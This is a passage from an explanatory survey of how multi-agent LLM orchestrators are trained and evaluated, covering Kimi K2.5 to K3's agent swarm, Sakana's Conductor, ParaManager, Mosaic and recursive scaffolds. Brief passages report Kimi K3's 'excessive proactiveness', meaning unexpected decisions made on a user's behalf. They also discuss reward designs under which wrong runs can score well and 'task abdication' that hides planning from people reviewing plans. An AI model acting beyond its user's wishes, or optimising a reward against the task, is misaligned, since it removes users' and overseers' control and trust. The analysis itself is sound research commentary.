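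The measure reflects time but not total work. Both splits use 302 total steps, slightly more than the solo agent. Sixty subagents with one company each would need only 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 critical steps, but each would have to read its own instructions and start from scratch. Two subagents doing identical work in parallel take no more critical steps than one. Users do pay for the extra work, however, and Moonshot AI warns that a swarm task uses several times the credits of an ordinary agent task.

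### Tasks that favour parallel work

Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls. *Kimi K2.5* describes two main kinds of synthetic task: wide searches, which need many independent sources at once, as with the list of companies, and deep searches, which need several lines of reasoning that the orchestrator combines only at the end. Other tasks imitate real work, such as analysing long documents or downloading many files.

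The task prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. Moonshot therefore describes the orchestrator as learning from experience whether, when and how to do so, with no assumption that parallel work is better.

This is true of the prompts but less true of the training as a whole. Moonshot designed the tasks to favour parallel work, limited the one resource that parallel work saves, and rewarded the model for creating subagents until it did so habitually. People no longer specify how to split a task, but the training strongly encouraged the model to split it. A model trained this way might delegate too readily on tasks that suit a single agent, such as tracking down a bug where each clue depends on the previous one. Moonshot's swarm tests can't show whether it does, because they all involve research or other work that divides fairly well.

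During training, accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rose together. This is consistent with better delegation improving the results, but the extra rewards and the time limit also pushed parallelism up, so the joint rise alone does not show that delegation caused the gain in accuracy.

### Moonshot's results

Moonshot compared K2.5 as a single agent with K2.5 in swarm mode on three tests. BrowseComp is the web-search test that Anthropic also used. WideSearch asks for large collections of facts, much like the company list. Its item F1 score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of wanted items that the system found. Moonshot built the third test, Swarm Bench, which includes batch downloads, tasks with more than 100 input documents and texts of more than 100,000 words.

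| Test | Single agent | Swarm | Step limit, orchestrator | Step limit, each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 15 | 100 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.8% | 79.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 100 | 50 |

The report gives the single agent's WideSearch score as 72.8% in its introduction and 72.7% in its results table. All these figures are Moonshot's own. The WideSearch scores are averages over four runs, but Moonshot appears to have run BrowseComp only once.

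The BrowseComp gain of 17.8 points shrinks under a fairer comparison. In the single-agent runs that scored 60.6%, a task counted as failed if the agent's context went over 256,000 tokens. A single agent would have failed the 60-company task this way however well it searched, because the web pages came to 540,000 tokens. Moonshot also tested a single agent that discards its history when its context gets too full, and it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the swarm's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from having more room to read, which the much cruder method of discarding history also provides. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management, and reports that it needed fewer critical steps than the agent that discarded its history.

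The step limits on BrowseComp also left the orchestrator little choice but to delegate, although PARL is supposed to teach it to choose between delegating and working alone. The orchestrator had 15 steps and each subagent had 100, so it would soon have run out if it had tried to do all the research itself.

The gain in speed is larger. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with larger speedups at higher target scores. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a fixed reference, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. In the launch post, Moonshot AI describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which it expects to produce a similar reduction in actual time. It also claims that internal tests showed an 80% cut in running time, but gives no details.

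None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PARL. Doing so would require comparing K2.5 with a version that has the same two tools but no training in delegation, since a prompted orchestrator might achieve much of the same gain. A comparison with best-of-N at equal token use would show how much of the gain comes from doing more work. The published results support the narrower claim that the complete system beats the same model working alone and is considerably faster on wide searches. Other researchers have since tested how well models orchestrate under conditions the developers did not choose.

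### From K2.6 to K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, raising the limits from K2.5's 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls. These are product limits, and raising them does not show that the orchestrator had learned to divide work better. In one demonstration, the swarm looked for the three leading creators in each of 100 YouTube niches.

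According to Verdent, which publishes a guide to the model, Moonshot reports that K2.6 in swarm mode scores 86.3% on BrowseComp, up from 78.4% for K2.5. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference comes from further training. Moonshot has not disclosed what changed, so the improvement could come from a better orchestrator, better subagents or both. Moonshot also gives very different BrowseComp scores on its K2.6 page, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm. It does not explain how these relate to the results in the technical report, so they are not much use as evidence.

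The swarm in Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is harder to connect to a training method, though its deployment is clear. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* offers a "K3 Swarm" model with up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. An example in the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), uses more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events.

The training is less clear. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, with agent runs of up to a million tokens. It doesn't mention subagents or PARL. Diogenes's notes on the report, in *Kimi K3*, add that Moonshot trained nine expert models, each for a particular domain and level of effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them.

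The help page attributes Agent Swarm to PARL. But it also repeats the account of the stock-market project and the speed figures that Moonshot published for earlier models, so the attribution may have been copied from the older text too. It is plausible that K3 was trained with PARL or learned from a model that was, but the help page is weak evidence for this.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports BrowseComp scores of 91.2% when the agent compresses its context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it uses the full window of about a million tokens without compression. Both are higher than K2.6's score with a swarm, and neither is labelled as a swarm result. K3 is a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether swarms help, but it is consistent with the suspicion that the K2.5 swarm gained a good deal from extra context. The pages for all 60 companies would fit in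 K3's window, although a single agent would still have to read them one after another.

### Planning authority and the blame for errors

Moonshot freezes the subagents, so only the orchestrator learns from the results. Only the orchestrator has the tools for creating agents and assigning work, and it decides on the subtasks, writes the roles and combines the replies. Each subagent receives a task and sends back one message, so subagents cannot negotiate over their assignments or share findings with each other. They still plan on a small scale, choosing what to search for and when to stop over up to 100 steps of research. But if the orchestrator does not specify whether a predecessor company counts, no subagent can tell that the others are using a different rule.

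This concentration comes from the tools as much as from the training. Moonshot describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, so they may have been about as able to orchestrate, but they lacked the tools to do it. People also keep some authority through code, mainly through the step limits.

Freezing the subagents makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement during training. If the subagents and the tasks stay the same and the average score rises, the improvement must come from the orchestrator. Moonshot AI goes further on its K2.6 page, writing that all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's scheduling decisions. That claim describes how PARL assigns reward rather than what caused any particular result, because a subagent can still ruin a well-planned run.

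In the *Kimi K2.5* technical report, Moonshot acknowledges that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the subagents worked flawlessly, and that a failure does not mean they all made mistakes. The orchestrator gets the same reward whether a subagent correctly guesses a company's founding year or finds it in the company's records. The orchestrator could therefore learn to accept confident guesses if they are right often enough. PARL does not train the subagents on this unreliable signal, but it still trains the orchestrator on it.

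A finished run is fairly easy to inspect because the orchestrator writes its instructions in ordinary language and each subagent's reply is a single message. To test whether one reply caused an error, an investigator could correct that reply, rerun the orchestrator several times from that point, and see whether the error disappears. Finding out why the orchestrator split the task as it did is harder.

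One of Moonshot's own examples shows how hard it is to tell learned delegation from instructed delegation. The user asks K2.5 to analyse 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours in total, and to build a web page from them. The orchestrator launches 32 subagents, one per video, and later nine more to cut clips. In its written reasoning, it refers to a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, that it should use parallel subagents for videos of 25 MB or more. The split may therefore owe more to that rule than to PARL. Running the task again without the file would help to separate their effects.

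Moonshot also still uses written instructions to correct unwanted habits that training produces. In the K3 launch post, it lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. It explains that training concentrated on long, difficult tasks, so K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. It advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or AGENTS.md.

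## The Conductor: a small trained model that directs larger ones

Kimi K2.5 directs frozen subagents drawn from its own earlier checkpoints, so its planner is about as capable as its workers. The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a planner that is much weaker than the models it directs. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes this planner, the Conductor, which has 7 billion parameters and assigns work to models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts, whereas K2.5 receives the results of one batch of subagents before it plans the next.

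### A plan in three lists

The Conductor reads a question and a numbered list of workers, reasons briefly, and writes three lists of equal length. The first list names the worker for each step, the second gives that worker's subtask in ordinary language, and the third specifies which earlier steps the worker can read. A plan can have up to five steps. The scaffold runs them in order and returns the last worker's output as the answer.

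One example is a programming problem about "complete" subarrays. A subarray is an unbroken stretch of a list of numbers, and it is complete if it contains every distinct value in the list. In the list 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, four stretches contain all of 1, 2 and 3. The Conductor's plan for a program that counts them has two steps:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier steps it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
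| 1 | Model 2 | "Develop an efficient algorithm to count the number of complete subarrays of an array" | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | "Implement the algorithm described by the previous agent in Python" | All |

Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor only the workers' numbers, so that it would try every worker without being biased by familiar names. Other examples, which match numbers to names, suggest that model 2 is GPT-5 and model 0 is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

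The third list lets the Conductor arrange the workers in different ways. If every worker can read all earlier steps, they form a chain. If the first three can read no earlier steps and the fourth can read all of them, the first three make independent attempts and the fourth compares them.

### The reward and the training

A plan scores 0 if the scaffold cannot read the three lists, 0.5 if the plan runs but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each score only with the others for the same question. Four plans that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 receive advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Once every plan is readable, the half point has no effect, because scores of 1 and 0.5 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. The reward has no term for the number of steps, the cost or the use of several workers.

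Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 960 problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. Each of the 200 updates used 64 plans for each of four problems, for a total of 51,200 plans. Training required only two GPUs, not counting the computing used to produce the workers' answers. The workers were the three commercial models, Gemma 3 27B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning.

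Training changes only the orchestrator, as with K2.5. Credit assignment is a little easier for the Conductor because all its decisions fit into one response of at most 1,024 tokens. But one score still covers the whole plan, so a bug in Gemini's step also counts against the choice of GPT-5 for the first step.

### How much the Conductor adds

With generous limits on the workers' output, the Conductor scored higher than every single worker on all seven tests.

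| Test | Conductor | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.9% | GPT-5, 82.9% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 37.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.3% | GPT-5, 90.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 99.4% | GPT-5, 99.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 94.1% | GPT-5, 93.5% |
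| RLPR (general reasoning) | 44.8% | GPT-5, 42.2% |

Most of these margins are small. AIME has only 30 questions, so the lead there is less than one question on average. The Conductor's plans also average three steps, so it typically makes three worker calls, compared with one call for the single model.

The margins are wider in a second comparison, which capped each worker call at 4,096 tokens and set reasoning to the minimum. Over four tests of the kinds used in training, the Conductor averaged 72.4%. Gemini, the best single worker, averaged 64.1%, or 67.6% with five times the token limit. GPT-5 averaged 64.5% when it could revise its own answer up to five times. Some of the Conductor's lead probably comes from the extra tokens it gets with each step, but a single model given more tokens still scored lower.

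Earlier routing methods, which choose from preset models or arrangements, did worse. Mixture-of-Agents, which here has one model combine answers from all seven workers, averaged 62.1%, partly because weak workers' wrong answers misled that model. MASRouter reached 56.9%, Smoothie 56.5% and RouterDC 52.4%. Nielsen and colleagues report that MASRouter cost about 1.3 cents a question and the Conductor about 2.4, although MASRouter used more tokens. This contradicts their statement that only RouterDC was cheaper to run than the Conductor.

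Nielsen and colleagues compared the small, trained Conductor with much larger prompted models, a comparison Moonshot did not publish for its own trained orchestrator. They gave the Conductor's job to GPT-5 and Gemini, with the same prompt, a choice of the three strongest workers, and unlimited retries when a plan was unreadable. Over four tests, the Conductor averaged 75.6%, Gemini 71.6% and GPT-5 70.0%. Most of the Conductor's lead over Gemini came from LiveCodeBench, where it scored 83.9% to Gemini's 70.3%, but it had trained on older questions from that test. Gemini was very slightly ahead on GPQA, and the two tied on AIME.

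Other experiments removed one part of the method at a time. The average over three tests was 69.8% when every worker was GPT-5, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 alone and 72.9% for the full Conductor. Most of the gain on those tests therefore came from choosing among different models. The wording of the subtasks mattered mainly for programming. A version that told every worker simply to solve the user's question scored 58.6% on LiveCodeBench under the tight limits, down from 64.3%, while scores on the other three tests fell by less than a point.

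### Verification and the division of roles

Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but rarely included checks. By the end, its plans often included planners, requests for workers to show their reasoning, and steps to verify and refine an answer. It also learned to use more steps for harder tasks, with about two for a typical MMLU question and three or four for LiveCodeBench.

The Conductor learned some quite specific strategies. For its best LiveCodeBench results, it used Gemini and Claude as planners and had GPT-5 write the final code. On some BigCodeBench problems, GPT-5 kept adding unwanted details to a chart's title, and the Conductor succeeded by having the much smaller Qwen3-32B check the format at the end.

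Verification emerged only partly from the reward, though Nielsen and colleagues describe these strategies as emerging naturally from it. The Conductor's prompt contains four worked examples, some of which already end with a worker checking earlier answers. The researchers took these examples from preliminary training runs rather than inventing them, but the final model still didn't have to discover verification on its own. Without the examples, its LiveCodeBench score was 54.9% instead of 64.3%. The reward probably taught the Conductor when a check is worthwhile and which worker should do it, more than the idea of checking.

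### ParaManager and AOrchestra

A plan written in advance cannot account for what the workers find. Nielsen and colleagues addressed this with a recursive version that reads the final answer and either accepts it or writes a second plan. It raised the score on BigCodeBench from 37.8% to 40.0% and on GPQA from 81.3% to 82.3%, but did not change the score on AIME.

ParaManager can respond to its workers' results more often than the Conductor. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained this 4-billion-parameter model to work in up to 12 rounds, with up to four parallel calls in each. In one example, it gave the same counting problem to two workers, which returned 21 and 45. In the next round, it asked a reviewer to find the error, and the reviewer identified that the first worker's code had wrongly ruled out leading zeros. If the Conductor had scheduled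 a check in advance, its instructions could not have addressed this particular disagreement.

ParaManager first learned by imitating 4,470 successful runs of a larger model, including runs that recovered from tool failures. Without this stage, reinforcement learning led it to stop using tools and answer directly, much like the serial collapse that Moonshot saw. Reinforcement learning then used a reward with four parts, each worth at most 1:

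$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{diversity}} + R_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The diversity part gives half a point each for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and for using at least three different tools. The efficiency part rewards short runs and cheap tools. A run that solves a problem with one tool and no parallel calls can score 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, but so can a run that gets the same problem wrong, if it uses enough tools in parallel and stays within budget. Moonshot phased out its rewards for delegating, but Yuan and colleagues define theirs as a fixed sum, so a habit of working in parallel may come partly from the reward.

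The complete system averaged 70.5% over eight tests, compared with 66.5% when ParaManager could make only one call at a time and 63.4% after imitation alone. It divided its calls almost evenly among three worker models. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as the use of complementary strengths, and restricting the system to one worker model did lower the average to 65.5%. But choosing workers at random would also divide the calls evenly.

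*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a way of describing subagents. It defines each one by an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The orchestrator chooses all four each time it delegates, and its only other action is to finish. Treating context as a separate choice seems to help. On 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, subagents succeeded 96% of the time with context the orchestrator selected, 86% with no context and 84% with the full context.

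AOrchestra's main results involve no training. With Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and subagent, it scored 80.0% on GAIA, compared with 66.1% for the best competing system using the same model. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,000 recorded runs by Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-8B's score as orchestrator rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, but the cost per task nearly doubled and it made 56% more attempts, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. This training targeted the instruction, context and tools. To improve the choice of model, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study earlier runs and rewrite the orchestrator's prompt.

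| | Conductor | ParaManager | AOrchestra (fine-tuned version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| What training shapes | Subtasks, choice of workers, what each can read | Subtasks, choice of tools and models, parallel calls | Subtasks, context, choice of tools |
| What stays fixed | Workers | Workers, their role prompts, the model that writes the final answer | Subagent models |
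| When it plans | Once, before any worker starts | Before each round | Before each subtask |

### Reading the plan before it runs

People can check a complete plan before any worker acts. A reader of the subarray plan, for example, can see that no worker tests the code, and could add a third step to test it. A program could also reject any plan that sends confidential data to a particular company.

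Some mistakes are also visible in the plan. A 3-billion-parameter version of the Conductor once told its first worker to give the value "without explanations", apparently because the user had asked for a bare final answer. The second worker was supposed to verify that answer but would have had no reasoning to check.

But a readable plan can contain little of the actual planning. The hard part of the subarray problem is the algorithm, which the Conductor leaves entirely to GPT-5. In a second example with the same problem, it asks Gemini to break the task into subtasks and tells the next worker to follow Gemini's plan. Nielsen and colleagues call this "task abdication". Someone who reads that plan in advance learns who will do the planning, but not what the workers will do. The reward does not discourage abdication, and training could make it more common if stronger workers plan better than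 the Conductor. The Conductor still chooses who plans, but a model that Sakana did not train then does much of the planning during the run.

The plan also does not show why the Conductor chose these workers. The reasoning printed before the lists only repeats who will do what. If the worker numbers mean the same as in the other examples, GPT-5 designs the algorithm and Gemini writes the code. That is surprising, because Nielsen and colleagues report that the opposite arrangement worked far better on LiveCodeBench. The plan would read the same if the choice came from a habit formed in early training, chance in sampling, or imitation of a worked example, or if the order hardly mattered on a problem that either model could solve alone.

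Sakana could investigate this easily because it has the Conductor's weights. It could generate a hundred plans for the same problem to see how often this order appears, then repeat the test with earlier checkpoints and without the worked examples. Running both orders many times would show whether the order affects the answer.

### When the workers belong to other companies

Suppose the finished program returns 2 instead of 4 for the list 1, 3, 1, 2, 2. An efficient method finds the shortest complete stretch from each starting point, then counts every longer stretch from the same point. A program that counts only the shortest stretches returns 2. A reader could check GPT-5's message to see whether its algorithm left out the longer ones or Gemini dropped them when writing the code. Failure attribution is easy here because there are only two workers and two messages.

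Explaining why that worker made the mistake is harder. Sakana can test the causes it controls, for example by raising the token limit or rewriting the subtask and running the step again. But the cause could also be how OpenAI trained GPT-5, or a change Google made to Gemini without changing its name. Sakana cannot inspect either, so it can only send the same message many times and compare the answers with earlier ones. Moonshot can do more with K2.5, because it has the weights of both the orchestrator and the subagents.

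A change in a worker can also turn a good plan into a bad one. The Conductor learned how to divide roles by training with particular versions of the workers. On LiveCodeBench problems, for example, it would probably keep leaving the final code to GPT-5 even if GPT-5 became worse at coding. Nielsen and colleagues made the Conductor more adaptable by fine-tuning it on random subsets of the workers. With only open models available, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. This fine-tuning prepares the Conductor for losing workers, but it may not help if a worker changes unnoticed.

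In June 2026, Sakana AI launched a product based partly on the Conductor. *Sakana Fugu* describes a service that users call like a single model, while it selects workers, delegates and verifies internally. The company presents its replaceable workers as protection against losing access to any one provider, and cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Users' own software never has to handle a plan, so checking the plan falls mainly to Sakana. Sakana AI says in the product's code repository, also titled *Sakana Fugu*, that it updates the pool of workers and retrains its coordinators as new models appear. If an answer gets worse after an update, either the new workers or the new planner could be responsible, and users would need Sakana's help to test them separately.

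## Training parent and subagents together

Kimi K2.5's subagents and the Conductor's workers stay fixed while the orchestrator learns. Other researchers train both the delegating agent, often called the parent, and its subagents, using the same weights for both. A subagent can then learn to return what the parent needs, but several agents have to learn from one score for the whole run.

### Adaptive Parallel Reasoning

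Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, published in April 2025, nine months before K2.5. They trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 1, 4, 6 and 8 can make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). The model searches by trying operations and backing out of dead ends, which soon fills its 4,096-token context window.

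The model can split the search with two operations. `spawn` takes a list of texts and starts one child thread for each, so one child might explore the solutions that begin with 8 − 6 and another those that begin with 8 × 4. Each child runs on the parent's weights but receives only its own text. A child finishes with `join`, which sends a message back to the parent. In Countdown, that message contains a solution if the child found one, and the dead ends never enter the parent's context. Threads cannot read each other's work before they join, and a later method, *ThreadWeaver* (2025), keeps this restriction.

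Pan and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500,000 searches generated by an ordinary program. That program chose at random, about one time in ten, to explore a branch in parallel, so its examples showed how to explore branches in parallel but not when to do it. They then used reinforcement learning with GRPO to reward correct solutions, training the parent and child threads together.

| What both methods had | Parallel threads | Single-thread search |
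|---|---|---|
| A 4,096-token context window | 83.4% | 60.0% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 80.1% | 66.6%, by majority vote over seven attempts |
| About 5 seconds per puzzle | 75.2% | 57.3% |

The first row compares the models after reinforcement learning, and the second before it. In the timed test, the child threads could use seven extra GPUs. Before reinforcement learning, the parallel model also beat best-of-8, by 80.1% to 68.4% at about 24,000 tokens. With fewer than 4,000 tokens, it did worse than a single thread because it used some of those tokens to manage the threads.

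Reinforcement learning raised the parallel model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, and its average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. To find out whether the model had learned to search better or only to search more, Pan and colleagues made it use ten threads before and after training. It scored 83.2% before and 83.3% after. On this puzzle, reinforcement learning therefore improved accuracy almost entirely by teaching the model to start more threads, rather than to divide the search between them better.

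### How Mosaic trains each agent in a run

*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer difficult questions by searching the web. The parent can search, open a page or call `fork` with one to three tasks, and the scaffold starts a subagent for each task. Subagents can search and open pages but cannot fork. The parent waits for all of them to finish and can then fork again, up to ten times in a run.

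After each fork call, the parent receives one message that lists every subagent's task, its status, and either its result or the reason it failed. The status "success" means only that the scaffold found a non-empty answer inside the required tags, so a subagent that returns a wrong answer, such as the wrong year, is also marked "success".

A run with M subagents produces M + 1 training segments, one for the parent and one for each subagent. A subagent's answer appears both in its own segment, where training changes the answer's probability, and in the parent's segment, where the answer is only input, as it was for K2.5's orchestrator.

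The simplest way to train these segments is broadcasting, which gives all of them the run's GRPO advantage. Mosaic adjusts this in two ways. One depends on how many sessions the run used, where each agent's work in its own context counts as a session:

$$A_{\text{run}} = (1 - 0.2\,u)\,A$$

Here $A$ is the GRPO advantage, and $u$ ranks the run among those with the same outcome, from −1 for the fewest sessions to +1 for the most. Using few subagents increases the credit for a successful run by up to 20%, but it also increases the penalty for a failed run by up to 20%, because the failed run may have stopped too early.

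The other adjustment estimates what each subagent contributed. Xu and colleagues take the correct answer and measure how probable the model finds it, given the parent's context just before the fork and again after the results arrive. They normalise the change against other subagents' results on the same question, which gives $\hat r_j$ for subagent $j$, and add a tenth of it to that subagent's advantage:

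$$A_j = A_{\text{run}} + 0.1\,\hat r_j$$

The parent's segment has no such term because it ends with the final answer, so the choice to fork receives credit only through the result of the whole run.

### One right subagent and one wrong one

Suppose the question is when a company was founded, and the correct answer is 1987. One subagent finds the company's registration and returns 1987. The other mistakenly returns 1994, the year of a merger. The parent compares the two answers and chooses 1987 because it comes from the registration.

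If four of the eight runs in the group succeed, this run's GRPO advantage is +1. If it also used the fewest sessions of those four, Mosaic raises this to +1.2. The contributions below are invented. When the parent sends the two tasks in separate fork calls, $\hat r$ is +1.5 for the correct reply and −1.5 for the wrong one.

When the parent sends both tasks in one call, both replies arrive in the same message. As Xu and colleagues describe the calculation, the contexts before and after are then identical for the two subagents, so they get the same $\hat r$, here +0.5.

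| Segment | Broadcasting | Mosaic, separate fork calls | Mosaic, one fork call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, answers 1987 | +1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Subagent that returned 1987 | +1 | +1.35 | +1.25 |
| Subagent that returned 1994 | +1 | +1.05 | +1.25 |

Every number in the table is positive, so training makes the behaviour in all three segments more likely, including mistaking a merger for a founding. Separate fork calls weaken this effect slightly, but $\hat r$ would have to reach −12 to cancel it. Mosaic also drops any contribution term large enough to reverse the sign of the run's advantage, so that the final result matters most. A subagent in a successful run can therefore never receive a negative advantage in a group like this one, which has both successes and failures. If all eight runs succeed, Mosaic instead ranks them by number of sessions and gives the runs with the most sessions a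 negative advantage, but this discourages their good subagents along with their bad ones. The model has to unlearn the merger mistake mainly from runs in which the wrong year reaches the final answer.

The measured contribution of a subagent's reply also depends on what is already in the parent's context. A correct reply that repeats this information may score close to zero, even if the subagent researched it carefully.

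### Mosaic's results

Xu and colleagues tested the model on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, both with subagents and with compaction, in which a single agent summarises its context when it fills up.

| Training | Alone | With subagents | With compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 21.6% | 24.8% |
| GRPO as a single agent | 32.0% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Broadcasting | Not tested | 31.4% | 35.3% |
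| Mosaic | Not tested | 32.5% | 38.9% |

Joint training of parent and subagents barely helped. Mosaic with subagents answered about six more questions than a model that had trained and worked alone. That difference and Mosaic's one-point lead over broadcasting could both easily be chance, since sampling error on a score like this is about 1.3 points. The 10.1% relative improvement that Xu and colleagues report in their introduction comes from compaction. Mosaic did use fewer sessions per run than broadcasting (3.8 versus 4.4).

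Removing one adjustment at a time showed that each improved on broadcasting. Combining them helped clearly more with compaction but only slightly more with subagents. Xu and colleagues suggest the gain with subagents was small because one subagent's result can influence several later sessions, so its immediate effect is a poor estimate of its real contribution. Subagents in the same fork call also receive identical scores, which may be another reason.

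There is better evidence that the sessions themselves became more useful. In runs with subagents, the share of sessions that made the correct answer more probable rose from 27% before training to 41% with broadcasting and 51% with Mosaic. The rise with broadcasting is more informative, because broadcasting rewards only the final answer, while Mosaic rewards this measure directly. But the parent was also learning, and its better instructions could have produced the same rise.

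### Recursive Language Models: prompting and training

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold in which a model calls itself on parts of a long input. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session, rather than in the model's context, and tells the model how long it is and how it begins. The model then writes code that reads parts of the variable and can call a language model like any other function.

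A few lines of code could loop over the 60 companies, send each one's pages from the 540,000 tokens of web text to a fresh model call, and collect the years in a table. An orchestrator that delegates through ordinary tool calls would have to write out its assignments one by one.

The main experiments involved no training. GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls, so the model was not strictly calling itself.

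| Test | GPT-5 alone | Stored input, no sub-calls | Stored input and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, searching 1,000 documents | 0.0% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| CodeQA, questions about large codebases | 24.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| OOLONG, classifying and counting entries | 44.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| OOLONG-Pairs, comparing pairs of entries | 0.1% | 43.9% | 58.0% |

On the first two tests, storing the input outside the context brought most of the improvement. Sub-calls mattered more on the OOLONG tests, where the model has to interpret nearly every line and can't rely on keyword searches.

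In a deeper version, sub-calls can make sub-calls of their own. With three levels, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0%. But the OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0% with one level to 26.0% with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's frequent syntax errors, which also occurred inside the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant sub-calls and a sharp increase in token use.

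In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 1,000 runs of a much larger model improved by a median of 28% across four tests. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) later used eight long, difficult tests to compare prompting with training.

| Average score | Qwen3-30B-A3B (weaker) | Qwen3.8-27B (stronger) |
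|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive scaffold, prompting only | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Imitation of guided runs | Not tested | 58.5 |

Prompting raised the stronger model's score by 15.6 points, and the best training raised it by another 12.4. The scaffold lowered the weaker model's score, and reinforcement learning on short tasks brought it back to about where it had been without the scaffold. After this training, the weaker model delegated in 36% of runs, down from 50%, while the stronger model's average number of sub-calls more than doubled. The same reward can therefore teach one model to delegate less and another to delegate more, depending on how well each delegates at the start.

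The imitation result depends heavily on another model's planning. Claude Opus 5.5 studied examples related to each test, worked out a program for solving them and created practice tasks that the same program would solve. Qwen3.8-27B then attempted the practice tasks with these programs as hints, and its successful runs became the training data. For three of the eight tests, ready-made answers replaced the sub-calls in the practice tasks, so the parent learned partly from answers that no subagent had produced.

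This training applied almost only to the parent's tokens. If the same weights also answer the sub-calls, those answers change too, even though the training gives no feedback on them.

### Scoring each subagent on its own task

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use a similar scaffold but train every agent in the run, including subagents that other subagents have started. Each agent receives its own reward:

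$$R = \text{own success} + \lambda \times \text{share of its direct subagents that succeeded}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a value used in one experiment, the parent in the founding-year example scores 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The subagent that returned 1987 scores 1, and the one that returned 1994 scores 0. The method then subtracts from each score the average score of the parents in other runs on the same question. If that average is 0.6, the advantages are +0.6 for the parent, +0.4 for the first subagent and −0.6 for the second. Training now discourages the merger mistake even though the run succeeded.

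This approach requires a way to check every subtask. Gandhi and colleagues could check subtasks exactly in an artificial crafting game, but had to use GPT-5-mini as a judge for questions about long transcripts. Where no check is available, they judge the subagent by whether the parent succeeded, which brings back much of the problem with broadcasting. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) treats evaluation as another skill the shared model must learn, and presents evidence that splitting tasks, solving them and evaluating them each need a separate training signal.

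### Avalon-M1's hired specialists

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to work as an organisation of agents. One agent, the chief executive, plans the work, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles, chooses their tools and can fire them. All the agents run on the same weights, so specialists such as a data engineer and a quantitative analyst differ only in their tools and what they have read. Specialists stay for the whole task unless fired. They message each other and can read any teammate's full trace.

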